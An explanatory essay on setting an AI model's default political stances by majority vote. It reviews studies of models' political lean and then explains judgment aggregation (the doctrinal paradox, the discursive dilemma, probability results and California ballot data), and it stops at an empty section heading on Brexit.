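# Setting an AI model's default political stances by aggregating public views: the problem of inconsistent majorities

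## What would it mean for the public to set an AI model's political stances?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that generates text in reply to text. People ask these models political questions and give them tasks in which a political position is hard to avoid, such as drafting a letter to a newspaper or summarising a dispute over immigration. The company that develops a model has considerable influence over how it responds. It could use that influence democratically, by asking an electorate about each issue and training the model to take the majority's side. But because political issues are logically connected, the majority positions can contradict one another even when each person's views are coherent. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists who study this problem call it judgment aggregation.

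The public would be setting the model's *default stance*, the position it expresses or acts on when neither the user nor the deploying company (a business that builds its own product on the model) has asked for a particular one. If a user requests a speech against rent control and the model writes it, we learn nothing about its default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses "default" in much the same sense, for the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Some of OpenAI's defaults, such as tone, may shift with the context of a conversation, while others, such as objectivity, change only in response to an explicit instruction.

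### Where a default stance shows

A model may reveal a political stance by answering yes or no when asked, for example, whether the country should build nuclear power stations. Most research has looked for stances this way, by giving models political questionnaires, but voters more often ask a model to do something than to state a position. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) therefore studied writing tasks in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They combined 107 proposals from Swedish voter guides, such as an aviation tax, with 77 kinds of writing task and three framings, and ran the resulting 24,717 prompts through each of six models.

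A finished text can support a proposal, oppose it or balance the two sides. Its emphasis can also give it a political slant. For example, an essay in favour of longer prison sentences may focus on victims or on public order. A model may also refuse to write a short persuasive post but agree to write a policy memo on the same proposal, which affects the kinds of argument its users can get. In the Swedish tests, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text, and Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. No model clearly favoured one party, and the positions in their texts varied with the issue and the task.

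A reply can also express a stance through its assumptions. For example, a user might ask how a government should cushion the job losses from a higher minimum wage. A reply that only lists remedies implies that the job losses will happen, which is one of the main points the two sides dispute.

Finally, models make choices, such as which comments to count as hate speech when moderating or which products to pick when shopping for a user. It is unclear how far political leanings carry over into such work. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, instructed models to adopt political personas and then had them label hate speech. The personas had a modest effect compared with the size of the model and the group that the speech attacked.

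### How a model acquires its dispositions

Developers first train a model to predict text from very large collections, after which it can continue almost any argument in any direction. They then narrow that range with preference training. Usually, a person compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. A second model learns from many such marks to score any reply, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its replies score higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) observes that this compresses many people's judgments into a single number that is supposed to hold for everybody. Preference training therefore already aggregates the opinions of whoever did the marking.

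The political effect of this stage can be large. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked three model families policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters, before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models were mostly near the political centre before this training, and all three families had moved left by the end of it, to near the average strong Democrat. Three families is a small sample. This stage also includes training on sample answers, so the shift cannot be attributed to preference marks alone.

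A developer can also set out the values and behaviour it intends for its models in a long document, which McMullan and Frazier (2026) call an AI constitution in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* Developers use these documents to generate practice material, choose examples for the model to imitate and score its replies. By their count, only two companies publish a stand-alone document of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains at length what honesty is and why it matters, while OpenAI's Model Spec reads more like case law, with sample prompts and examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. Employees write most of both documents. At OpenAI, any employee may propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Outside comments do lead to revisions, but the company decides what to change.

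Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, show that preference training and a constitution are both techniques for putting values into a model, and that neither determines whose values those are. Either method can therefore be democratic or elitist, depending on whether the values come from, say, a referendum or a panel of philosophers. A developer could write a majority position into the constitution, or give it as a rule to the people who rate the model's replies.

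### Why the public should decide, and why perhaps it should not

One argument for public control concerns who decides now. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) complains that a handful of employees, unrepresentative of the United States and even less so of users worldwide, choose values that affect billions of people, and that outsiders have no regular way to contest the choice. Some developers have experimented with public input, but Frazier considers the scale too small for the stakes. Another argument is that current defaults please some citizens more than others. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants rated replies from leading models. On average, liberals approved more than conservatives did of every model except Grok, although the lean varied by issue.

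Steingrüber and Baum set out the argument from legitimacy more carefully. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove their own view correct. A developer who builds contested values into a product therefore can't defend them just by saying they are true. If the people affected had a say, the values might gain a political justification in place of the missing theoretical one. But how much the values need a justification depends on whether the model really restricts anyone. An assistant that declines to buy meat is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket if shoppers can easily go elsewhere. If the same assistant had become the standard way to shop, they would have a real complaint.

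Much therefore depends on how much the available models differ, and on political questions they seem to differ little. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared the answers of 66 models to a Swiss voter guide with those of elected members of parliament. All 66 fell in one narrow region left of the parliament's average. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more closely (92.3% on average) than politicians of the same party did (88.6%). A user who dislikes one model's default can switch to a competitor and get much the same default, although the Swedish evidence suggests that Grok is a partial exception.

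An old objection to all this is that majorities can be wrong. Defenders of majority rule sometimes reply with Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. Steingrüber and Baum answer that real voters almost never meet those conditions. They add that a panel of experts could appeal to the same theorem, and that the theorem assumes a correct answer exists, which fits poorly with the uncertainty about values that motivated the vote. This last point seems to me the hardest to answer on questions of value.

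Many political disputes are partly about factual questions, such as whether a tax would reduce emissions. These questions have correct answers, and a majority can get them wrong.

It is also unclear whose majority should count. A model sold worldwide has no natural electorate, and Americans, paying users and everyone the model affects could each favor different stances. The electorate, the wording and the voting rule must be chosen before anyone votes, and Steingrüber and Baum note that the vote itself cannot justify those choices. Frazier adds that many contested questions may have no single right set of values to vote for, in which case a model would do better to represent a range of reasonable positions. Companies' current policies of even-handedness are closer to this approach. McMullan and Frazier argue that a US statute dictating the political content of an AI constitution would probably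 violate the First Amendment. If they are right, public control in the United States would depend largely on the developer's consent.

### How stable are models' political answers?

A developer who does consent still has to know what it is setting. A single reply is a poor guide, because a model's stance is whatever persists across different ways of asking about a topic. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) offers a useful test, comparing a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, response formats and translations.

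The wording of a question affects some models' political answers much more than others'. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on matched pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed commercial ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in fewer than 1%. Some of this movement may be reasonable, because loaded terms carry assumptions. Telling a model about the user's politics also moved answers towards the user's side in every model that gave enough usable replies, which is harder to excuse.

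*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt was written in.

Barmettler tested a different kind of stability, whether a model's general opinions carry over to concrete decisions. Eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda after reading the official summaries. On the voter guide questionnaire, the models had agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the referenda most of them agreed most with the centre. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its referendum votes. Grok voted yes only three times, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Eight models cannot establish much about models in general, but a developer who had matched a model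 to public opinion on a questionnaire would have little reason to assume that its decisions would also match.

The format of these tests may account for part of the pattern. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that a forced choice rules out a balanced answer, so an apparent lean may only show which option a model picks when it has to pick one. This objection applies less to the findings of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, who found shifts in free text too.

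Aldahoul and colleagues measured how often a model's answers to 46 policy questions fell on the same political side. They found models about as consistent as strongly partisan voters, and more consistent than the median voter. This is *ideological* consistency, which differs from logical consistency. A person who favours both gun rights and a carbon tax mixes right and left without contradicting herself, and someone whose views are all on the left can still hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Logical consistency is the kind that matters for public control of a model's stances on linked questions, and discussing it requires more exact terms.

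### The vocabulary of judgment aggregation

A proposition is a statement that a person can accept or reject. Take two:

- P: The voting age should be 16 in every public election.
- Q: The voting age should be 16 in local elections.

The *agenda* is the list of propositions, with their negations, on which we want a collective position. Here the agenda is P, not-P, Q and not-Q. A *judgment set* contains the propositions on the agenda that one person, or the group, accepts. By the usual definitions, given in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), a judgment set is *complete* if it contains each proposition on the agenda or its negation, and *consistent* if all its members can be true together.

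Local elections are public elections, so anyone who accepts P is committed to Q. Three judgment sets are therefore complete and consistent: {P, Q}, {not-P, Q} and {not-P, not-Q}. The set {P, not-Q} is complete but inconsistent. Someone who rejects P and has no view on Q holds a consistent but incomplete set.

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns individuals' judgment sets into one collective judgment set. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines the idea broadly enough to include dictatorship, in which one fixed person's judgments always become the group's. Majority voting on each proposition is a more attractive rule. Suppose that of 20 voters, 7 hold {P, Q}, 5 hold {not-P, Q} and 8 hold {not-P, not-Q}. P fails with 7 supporters and Q passes with 12. The collective judgment set is {not-P, Q}, which is consistent, although only a quarter of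 the voters hold it.

With this agenda, a majority can never accept P and reject Q, because every consistent voter who supports P also supports Q, so Q gets at least as many votes as P. Under other rules, this can happen. For example, if P needs a simple majority but Q needs two thirds, and 12 voters hold {P, Q} while 8 hold {not-P, not-Q}, each proposition gets 60% of the vote. P passes and Q fails, which is inconsistent even though every voter is consistent. A model trained on that outcome would support a voting age of 16 in all elections but oppose it in local ones, and any user who asked both questions in one conversation could see the contradiction.

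List (2008), in *Judgment aggregation*, asks how a group can form consistent collective judgments on a set of propositions from its members' individual judgments. Majority voting produces consistent judgments when the agenda is as simple as P and Q. Real political agendas contain many more propositions, with links that involve several at once. Can a developer turn public opinion on each issue in such an agenda into consistent positions?

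## How can consistent voters produce contradictory majority positions?

Majority voting can go wrong as soon as an agenda links three propositions. The standard illustration is a lawsuit over a breach of contract, heard by three judges. By law, the defendant is liable exactly when the parties had a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give the judges these views:

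| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has applied the law correctly, yet majorities find that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant is not liable. The plaintiff therefore wins if the court votes on the two issues and applies the law to the results, but loses if it votes directly on liability. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager named this the *doctrinal paradox*, where the doctrine is the legal rule that ties the issues to the verdict.

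Scholars disagree about when the paradox first appeared. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces it to a 1992 article by Kornhauser, and the contract example to a 1993 article by Kornhauser and Sager. Mongin denies that their 1986 paper, *Unpacking the Court*, contains the paradox, but that paper describes a criminal appeal with much the same structure. The defendant argues that the trial court admitted a coerced confession and that the jury selection was improper. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Two of the three would therefore overturn the conviction, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so a court that votes ground by ground upholds it. The paper calls this outcome "paradoxical", although the paradox's name and general definition came later.

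Others had noticed similar problems long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* tentatively credits the French mathematician Poisson, in 1837, and the Italian legal theorist Vacca, in 1921.

### From courts to any group that gives reasons

The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond the courtroom in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001). He imagines employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the protection would work. One employee thinks the danger is serious but the protection useless, another thinks the reverse, and a third accepts both points. A majority therefore accepts each reason for the sacrifice, but a majority also votes against making it.

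Pettit renamed the problem the *discursive dilemma*. He preferred "discursive" because the problem can arise without legal doctrine, in any group that makes judgments based on reasons, and "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a strict paradox. It can follow its members' majority view on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views coherent and adopt a position that most members reject.

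Mongin considered the formal change more important. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods of reaching a verdict, whereas the discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the set of propositions that the group accepts. The later definition doesn't require sorting the propositions into premises and conclusions. This suits a language model, which may have a default stance on every proposition in the agenda and has no particular verdict to reach.

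An electorate may not resemble a court. Mongin calls Pettit's extension of the dilemma to political society speculative, and Kornhauser and Sager think that many groups can ignore their members' reasons. In *The Many as One*, three friends are choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Jane vote for a bistro, and Lisa votes for a ribs place. Patricia and Lisa each chose on quality, but Jane thinks the ribs place has better food and picked the bistro because it is close. If the friends voted on reasons, a majority would choose quality as the test and a majority would rate the ribs place higher on quality, so they would go to the restaurant that two of them voted against. Kornhauser and Sager find it obvious that they should go to the bistro. They think legislatures should likewise follow the vote on outcomes in many decisions, such as which projects to fund, where the aim is to satisfy citizens'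 preferences.

This is a fair point about preferences, but the restaurant case is a poor analogy for a model's default stances. Some stances concern matters of fact, on which a voter can be mistaken. Users can also ask a model for its reasons, while the friends can go to dinner without discussing theirs.

### The carbon tax example

Consider an invented electorate of 100 voters and a proposed carbon tax, which is a charge on fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release. The agenda contains three propositions and their negations:

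- p: Cutting emissions faster is worth higher energy prices.
- q: A carbon tax would cut emissions faster.
- r: The government should introduce a carbon tax.

All the voters agree that r holds exactly when p and q both do. A voter's views on p and q therefore settle her view on r, which leaves four consistent and complete judgment sets:

| Voters | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
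| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 27 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (68) | Yes (62) | No (65) |

Suppose a developer trains a model to take the majority's side on each proposition. A user asks whether the government should introduce a carbon tax, is told no, and asks why. If the model replies that the tax would not cut emissions faster, it contradicts its stance on q. If it replies that faster cuts are not worth higher energy prices, it contradicts its stance on p. It could give another reason, such as the burden on people who have to drive to work, but that reason has no support from the public, because every voter agreed that p and q settle the question.

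Of the 65 voters who oppose the tax, 38 doubt that it would cut emissions faster and 32 doubt that faster cuts are worth the price, with 5 holding both doubts. Neither doubt is close to being a majority view. Even the more common one is limited to 38 of the 100 voters, and the other 62 think the tax would cut emissions faster.

The model's answer may also depend on where the user starts. If a user first gets the model to affirm p and q and then asks what follows, the model is likely to endorse the tax, but it will oppose the tax if asked about it directly. In a long document, such as a briefing on climate policy, the model would have to present all three stances together. A real model trained this way might depart from one of the three and so avoid the contradiction, but then an accident of training would have determined which majority was overruled.

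### Why three linked propositions can clash when two cannot

The contradiction arises because the majority for p and the majority for q are different groups of voters. Only the 35 voters who belong to both groups support the tax. Since 68 and 62 add up to 130, the two groups had to share at least 30 members, but they did not have to share more than 50. Pettit notes that this can happen with any number of premises, and more premises make it easier. If a policy depends on three conditions and 80 voters accept each one, a different 20 may reject each condition, leaving only 40 who accept all three.

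A more general description uses a *minimally inconsistent set*, a set of propositions that cannot all be true together, but becomes consistent if we drop any one of them. Given the agreed link, {p, q, not-r} is such a set. Dropping not-r leaves views held by the 35 supporters of the tax. Dropping q leaves views held by the 33 voters who think the tax would not work, and dropping p leaves views held by the 27 who think it is not worth the price. The set {not-p, not-q, r} is also inconsistent, but not minimally so, because not-p and r cannot both be true even without not-q.

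If every voter is consistent, majorities can never accept two propositions that cannot both be true. Suppose that more than half of the voters accept A and more than half accept B. These two groups must share at least one voter. That voter accepts both A and B, and she is consistent, so A and B can be true together. This is why the voting-age agenda produced no contradiction, and why one majority in the carbon tax example could not have accepted r while another rejected p.

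This proof does not carry over to three propositions, because three majorities need not have a single member in common. In fact, every minimally inconsistent set with three or more members will defeat majority voting in some electorate. To build one:

1. Pick three propositions from the set and divide the voters into three nearly equal groups.
2. Let each group reject a different one of the three and accept everything else in the set. This is a consistent view, because the propositions that remain can all be true, and anyone who accepts them is committed to rejecting the one left out.
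3. Count the votes. Each of the three chosen propositions has the support of about two thirds of the voters, and any others have unanimous support. The majority therefore accepts the whole set, which cannot all be true.

So majority voting guarantees consistency if and only if every minimally inconsistent set in the agenda has at most two members. On such agendas, any contradiction among the majority positions would have to include two positions that contradict each other. The impossibility theorems show that a much wider class of rules has the same problem as majority voting.

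Even simple agendas can fail this test. Any policy that depends on two separate conditions is enough to make an agenda fail, and the propositions need not include a conclusion. Suppose that a government pays for its spending only through taxes and borrowing, and that the public votes separately on whether it should collect less tax, spend at least as much as now, and avoid borrowing more. A third of the voters would accept higher borrowing to get the other two, a third would accept spending cuts, and a third would accept unchanged taxes. Each proposition then passes with two thirds of the vote. A model trained on the result would favour lower taxes, no spending cuts and no new borrowing, which is an impossible combination that no voter supported.

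The oldest related problem is the cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose that one third of voters rank a carbon tax first, regulation second, and subsidies third; another third rank regulation first, subsidies second, and the tax third; and the rest rank subsidies first, the tax second, and regulation third. Two thirds of voters then prefer the tax to regulation, regulation to subsidies, and subsidies to the tax, though a different two thirds in each case. If we treat each comparison as a proposition, and require that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, these three majority positions form a minimally inconsistent set. Mongin reads Condorcet this way, and notes that Condorcet himself called the majority's propositions an "inconsistent system". The earlier carbon tax example shows that majorities can be inconsistent even when voters don't rank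 options, since its voters only answer yes or no about a single proposal.

### What if voters dispute the link?

Real voters are unlikely to all agree that p and q settle whether to support the tax. Some might accept both and still oppose the tax because it burdens poor households, and others might want it for the revenue even if it didn't reduce emissions. So the contradiction may seem to come from assuming an agreement that no real electorate would reach.

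But the link is itself a proposition, so a developer can put it to a vote with the others. Suppose that 10 of the 35 voters who accept p and q reject the link and oppose the tax. The link still has 90 supporters, the votes on p and q don't change, and support for r falls to 25. The majority now accepts p, q and the link but rejects r by a wider margin than before, so its positions still contradict each other even though some voters reject the link.

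Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts disagree about the link between greenhouse gases and Arctic ice. The experts judge three propositions: that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration by 2050, that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice if they do, and that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice. The first expert accepts all three. The second accepts the first proposition but rejects the other two. The third accepts only the conditional. Majorities therefore conclude that greenhouse gases will exceed the concentration and that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice if they do, but also that it will not be free of ice.

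Mongin has reservations about this device in law, where the link is a doctrine that judges are supposed to apply. The doctrine may be a rule or a command rather than a proposition, and perhaps judges should not decide it by the same vote as the facts of the case. An electorate has no such doctrine to obey, so the reservation is weaker when the question is what a model should say about a carbon tax.

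The contradiction disappears if the link loses its majority. A model could then consistently accept p and q, deny that they settle the question, and oppose the tax. But it would have trouble explaining its position, because it would hold that something else matters without having a stance on what. The voters might not provide one either, since those who worry about poor households and those who want the revenue reject the link for opposite reasons. The developer could ask about further considerations, but every link that wins a majority gives the majorities another way to contradict each other.

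### Numbers in place of yes and no

Numerical answers keep information that yes-or-no votes discard, but the combined answers can still contradict one another. Dietrich and List show that this can happen whether a developer adopts the average of people's estimates or the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. For example, three experts might each estimate a country's productivity (output per worker), employment and GDP for the same future year. GDP must equal productivity multiplied by employment, and each expert's estimates satisfy this.

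| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Multiplying the median productivity by the median employment gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, but the average estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion. The averages would have been consistent if GDP were the sum of the other two quantities, because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages. This equality doesn't generally hold for products, and medians can be inconsistent even for sums.

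Political questions often have this form. For instance, the revenue from a carbon tax is the rate multiplied by the tonnes of carbon dioxide taxed. A model that used the public's average answer for each of these three quantities could give a user a revenue figure that does not equal the rate times the tonnage.

### Consistent packages that few or no voters hold

Even when the majority positions are consistent, they may form a package that hardly anyone supports. In the voting-age example, only a quarter of the voters held the winning judgment set. The share can fall to zero. Suppose a town votes separately on a new library, a new swimming pool and a new park. One third of the residents want only the library, one third only the pool and one third only the park. Each proposal loses by two to one, so the majority package is to build nothing, which no resident wanted. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker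 named this the paradox of multiple elections.

Ostrogorski's paradox, named after a Russian political scientist, is that most voters can prefer a package of positions even when a majority opposes each position in it. Take three unrelated proposals and 100 voters. Forty voters oppose all three. The other sixty divide into three groups of twenty, and each group supports a different two of the proposals. Every proposal then has 40 supporters and 60 opponents, so a model that follows the majority on each issue will oppose them all. But sixty of the voters disagree with that model on two issues out of three. If voters chose between it and a model that supported all three proposals, and each picked the one they agreed with more often, the second model would win by 60 votes to 40.

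In both cases, the positions can all be true together. The complaint is that the package represents the voters badly. A procedure that guarantees consistency may therefore still produce a model that most of the public would not choose.

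## How often would a real electorate produce contradictory majorities?

A developer needs to know how likely majorities are to contradict each other. Suppose that a policy is right exactly when *m* premises all hold, that each premise has the support of the same share *s* of a large electorate, and that a voter's view on one premise is independent of her views on the others. The share of voters who accept all the premises, and so accept the policy, is then *s* to the power *m*. The majorities contradict each other when *s* is above one half but *s* to the power *m* is below it.

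| Number of premises | Majorities clash if support for each premise is between |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% and 71% |
| 3 | 50% and 79% |
| 5 | 50% and 87% |
| 10 | 50% and 93% |

Suppose voters' views on each premise are statistically independent. If supporting a policy requires accepting five premises, and 85% of voters accept each one, only 44% accept all five and support the policy. Majorities can also reject every reason for a policy but support the policy itself, when any one reason is enough. If 40% of voters accept each of two such reasons, again independently, a majority rejects each one, but 64% accept at least one and therefore support the policy.

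Views on related questions are rarely independent. People who accept one premise of a policy often accept the others because they like the policy or the party behind it. This increases the overlap between the majorities and makes a contradiction less likely. If two premises each have support *s*, and voters' views on them have a correlation of *c* (0 if the views are unrelated, 1 if they always match), the share who accept both is *s*² + *c* × *s*(1 − *s*). At 70% support for each premise, a correlation of 0.05 is enough to give the policy a majority. The required correlation rises to 0.58 at 60% support and 0.80 at 55%, so narrow majorities are much more likely to produce a contradiction than large ones. A negative correlation also makes a contradiction more likely. In the carbon tax example, 35 voters accept both premises, compared with the 42 expected if their views were independent.

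### The effect of the number of voters

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how the risk changes with the size of the group. He published the work in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*. In his model there are two premises and a conclusion that holds exactly when both do. Each voter has the same probabilities of holding each of the four consistent judgment sets, and voters form their judgments independently of one another. These are some of his results:

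| Accept both premises | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Risk with 3 voters | With 101 voters | With 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 34% | 54% |
| 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 11% | 71% | over 99% |
| 55% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 13% | 16% | under 1% |

When all four judgment sets are equally likely, each premise wins a majority about half the time, and both win about a quarter of the time. The conclusion almost always loses because only about a quarter of voters accept it. The risk of contradictory majorities therefore approaches 25% as the group grows, but even a slight change in the probabilities can greatly change this result. List proved that the risk approaches certainty in large groups if each voter is more likely than not to accept each premise, but less likely than not to accept both. If any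 one of these three inequalities is reversed, the risk approaches zero.

On questions of fact, even a reasonably well-informed public can contradict itself. Suppose that both premises are true, and that each voter judges each premise correctly with the same probability, independently of the other. If that probability is above 50% but below 71%, a large electorate is almost certain to contradict itself. The risk disappears if the probability is above 71%, or if it is above 50% and at least one premise is false.

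List also compared this risk with the risk of Condorcet's cycles of majority preference. If each voter is even slightly more likely to rank the best option first than any other option, the probability of a cycle approaches zero as the electorate grows. List thinks this fits the striking lack of real examples. If he is right, the rarity of cycles doesn't show that contradictions between linked propositions are also rare.

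### When does the risk shrink?

The assumption that all voters share the same probabilities is unrealistic, since a coal miner and a climate scientist are unlikely to have the same chance of supporting a carbon tax. Liu and Xia (2021) drop this assumption in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*. They imagine an adversary who chooses each voter's probabilities from a permitted range and can coordinate these choices across voters in any way. Each voter's actual judgments are then drawn at random using those probabilities, independently of other voters'. This method is called *smoothed analysis* because the randomness makes the worst case less extreme.

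Their theorem covers any number of premises, any logical rule that derives the conclusion from them, and any *quota rule*, which accepts a proposition only if its support exceeds a fixed share of voters. It requires every voter to have at least some small probability of holding each judgment set. As the number of voters *n* grows, the highest risk that the adversary can achieve follows one of four patterns:

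| Highest risk | Condition |
|---|---|
| Zero | No combination of *n* consistent voters produces a contradiction. |
| Exponentially small in *n* | Contradictions are possible, but every average of the permitted probabilities gives a consistent result, however any ties are broken. |
| Of order 1/√*n* | Some average fails that test, but the conclusion just repeats or negates one premise, with matching quotas. |
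| Constant | None of the above holds. |

The lowest risk the adversary can achieve follows the same four patterns, except that an exponentially small risk requires only one of the averages to be safe, rather than all of them.

Liu and Xia give an example of each pattern. If every voter has a 64% or 70% chance of accepting both premises, the risk shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows and soon becomes negligible. The 1/√*n* pattern arises when contradictions come only from ties, for instance if a tied premise passes but a tied conclusion that repeats it fails. Such a tie becomes ten times less likely with a hundred times as many voters, and it cannot happen under majority voting with an odd number of voters. For the constant pattern, Liu and Xia let the adversary choose between giving all four judgment sets equal chances and giving 4% to rejecting both premises and 32% to each of the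 others. Even the lowest risk these choices allow does not shrink as the electorate grows.

A developer cannot remove a contradiction that exists in the population by polling more people. A larger sample only brings the measured shares closer to the true ones. If each premise has majority support in the population but the conclusion does not, a small poll may miss the contradiction by chance, but a large one will almost always show it.

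Neither paper estimates how often real opinion would produce contradictory majorities. As a crude guess, we could treat every possible division of voters among the four judgment sets as equally likely. Both premises then win majorities in a quarter of cases, and the conclusion loses in half of those, so one division in eight is contradictory. But real opinion is more structured than this, and that structure affects how often contradictions occur.

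### Ordering voters from left to right

The impossibility theorems assume that voters may hold any combination of consistent views. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that majority voting is safe under a restriction called *unidimensional alignment*. Voters are aligned if we can arrange them in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. Take five voters who agree that the government should tax wealth more heavily exactly when inequality is too high and the tax would reduce it:

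| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality is too high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The tax would reduce it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Tax wealth more heavily | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Any majority takes up more than half of the line, starting from one end, so it includes Voter 3, who stands in the middle. The majority therefore agrees with her on every proposition, and because her views are consistent, the majority's are too. With an even number of voters, a majority accepts a proposition exactly when both middle voters accept it.

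But alignment is easily broken. Suppose Voter 4 changes her mind and decides that inequality is not too high, but that the tax would reduce it. Each premise then has three supporters and the tax only two, so the majorities contradict each other. With two premises and an agreed link, alignment fails if the electorate contains at least one person who accepts both premises, one who accepts only the first, and one who accepts only the second. A country with millions of voters will always contain all three. However, List's condition is sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary, and a few voters out of line can cause a contradiction only if they tip a majority.

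*Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives less demanding conditions under which majorities are consistent. For example, voters can be ordered from left to right differently on each subject, so that someone is on the left on social questions and on the right on economic ones, as long as the propositions that could clash all belong to the same subject. Even without any ordering, majorities are consistent if every minimally inconsistent set contains two propositions that no voter accepts together, because any two majorities share at least one voter, so the two propositions cannot both win a majority. The paper also shows that, under a wide range of restrictions on voters' views, majority voting is the only consistent rule that treats all voters alike and does not favour acceptance over rejection. A developer whose public satisfied one of these conditions would therefore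 have a good reason to keep majority voting.

*Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups* (Kopecky and Betz, 2024) contains a rough version of the same idea. The paper's simulations used groups of 51 people judging 20 propositions connected by arguments. Majority views were consistent 95% of the time in the least diverse groups and 29% in the most diverse. They were consistent 79% of the time in highly polarised groups, but only about 30% in moderately polarised ones. This seems to be because, when people form one or two large blocs, a bloc can decide the majority view on many of the propositions together, and its members' shared views are consistent. Adding arguments did not reliably make the diverse groups more consistent, and sometimes made their contradictions more frequent.

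Kopecky and Betz invented the arguments and chose the groups to cover the whole range of diversity and polarisation, so these percentages aren't estimates for any real public. But they suggest that a public split into two camps may be easier to aggregate than one in which people combine positions in many different ways. Aldahoul and colleagues' findings on the median voter suggest that real voters often mix positions like this.

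### A contradiction in California's ballots

The best evidence comes from ballots that record each person's votes on several related questions. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, analysed almost 1.7 million ballots from Los Angeles County in the 1990 election, focusing on three environmental measures: one to protect forests and buy redwoods, one to pay for water projects, and one to pay for parks and wildlife. In the county, the forest and parks measures won more yes than no votes, while the water measure narrowly lost. Only 5.9% of voters chose that combination. About a quarter voted for all three, and another quarter voted against all three.

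The winning combination is not contradictory in itself, but List points out that a contradiction would follow if some further conclusion depended on it, or if voters had voted on it directly. The published counts also contain a simpler example. Of the 1.44 million people who voted on both the forest and parks measures, 52.0% supported the first and 52.5% the second, but only 39% supported both. If the ballot had also asked whether to adopt both measures, and people had answered consistently with their other votes, 61% would have said no. A model that followed these majorities would support each measure but oppose adopting both.

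Votes on the two measures had a correlation of about 0.47, so many people were voting for or against environmental spending in general. The majorities still contradicted each other. With majorities this narrow, avoiding the contradiction would have taken a correlation of about 0.91.

We can also use these ballots to test how well a single ordering fits real voters. The best ordering starts with people who rejected all three measures, followed by those who accepted only the forest measure, those who accepted forests and parks, and those who accepted all three. It fits 78.5% of the people who voted on all three measures. That is a good fit by most standards, but the remaining fifth changed the result, since the parks measure would have lost among the people who fit the ordering.

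### Leaving the European Union, and each way of leaving

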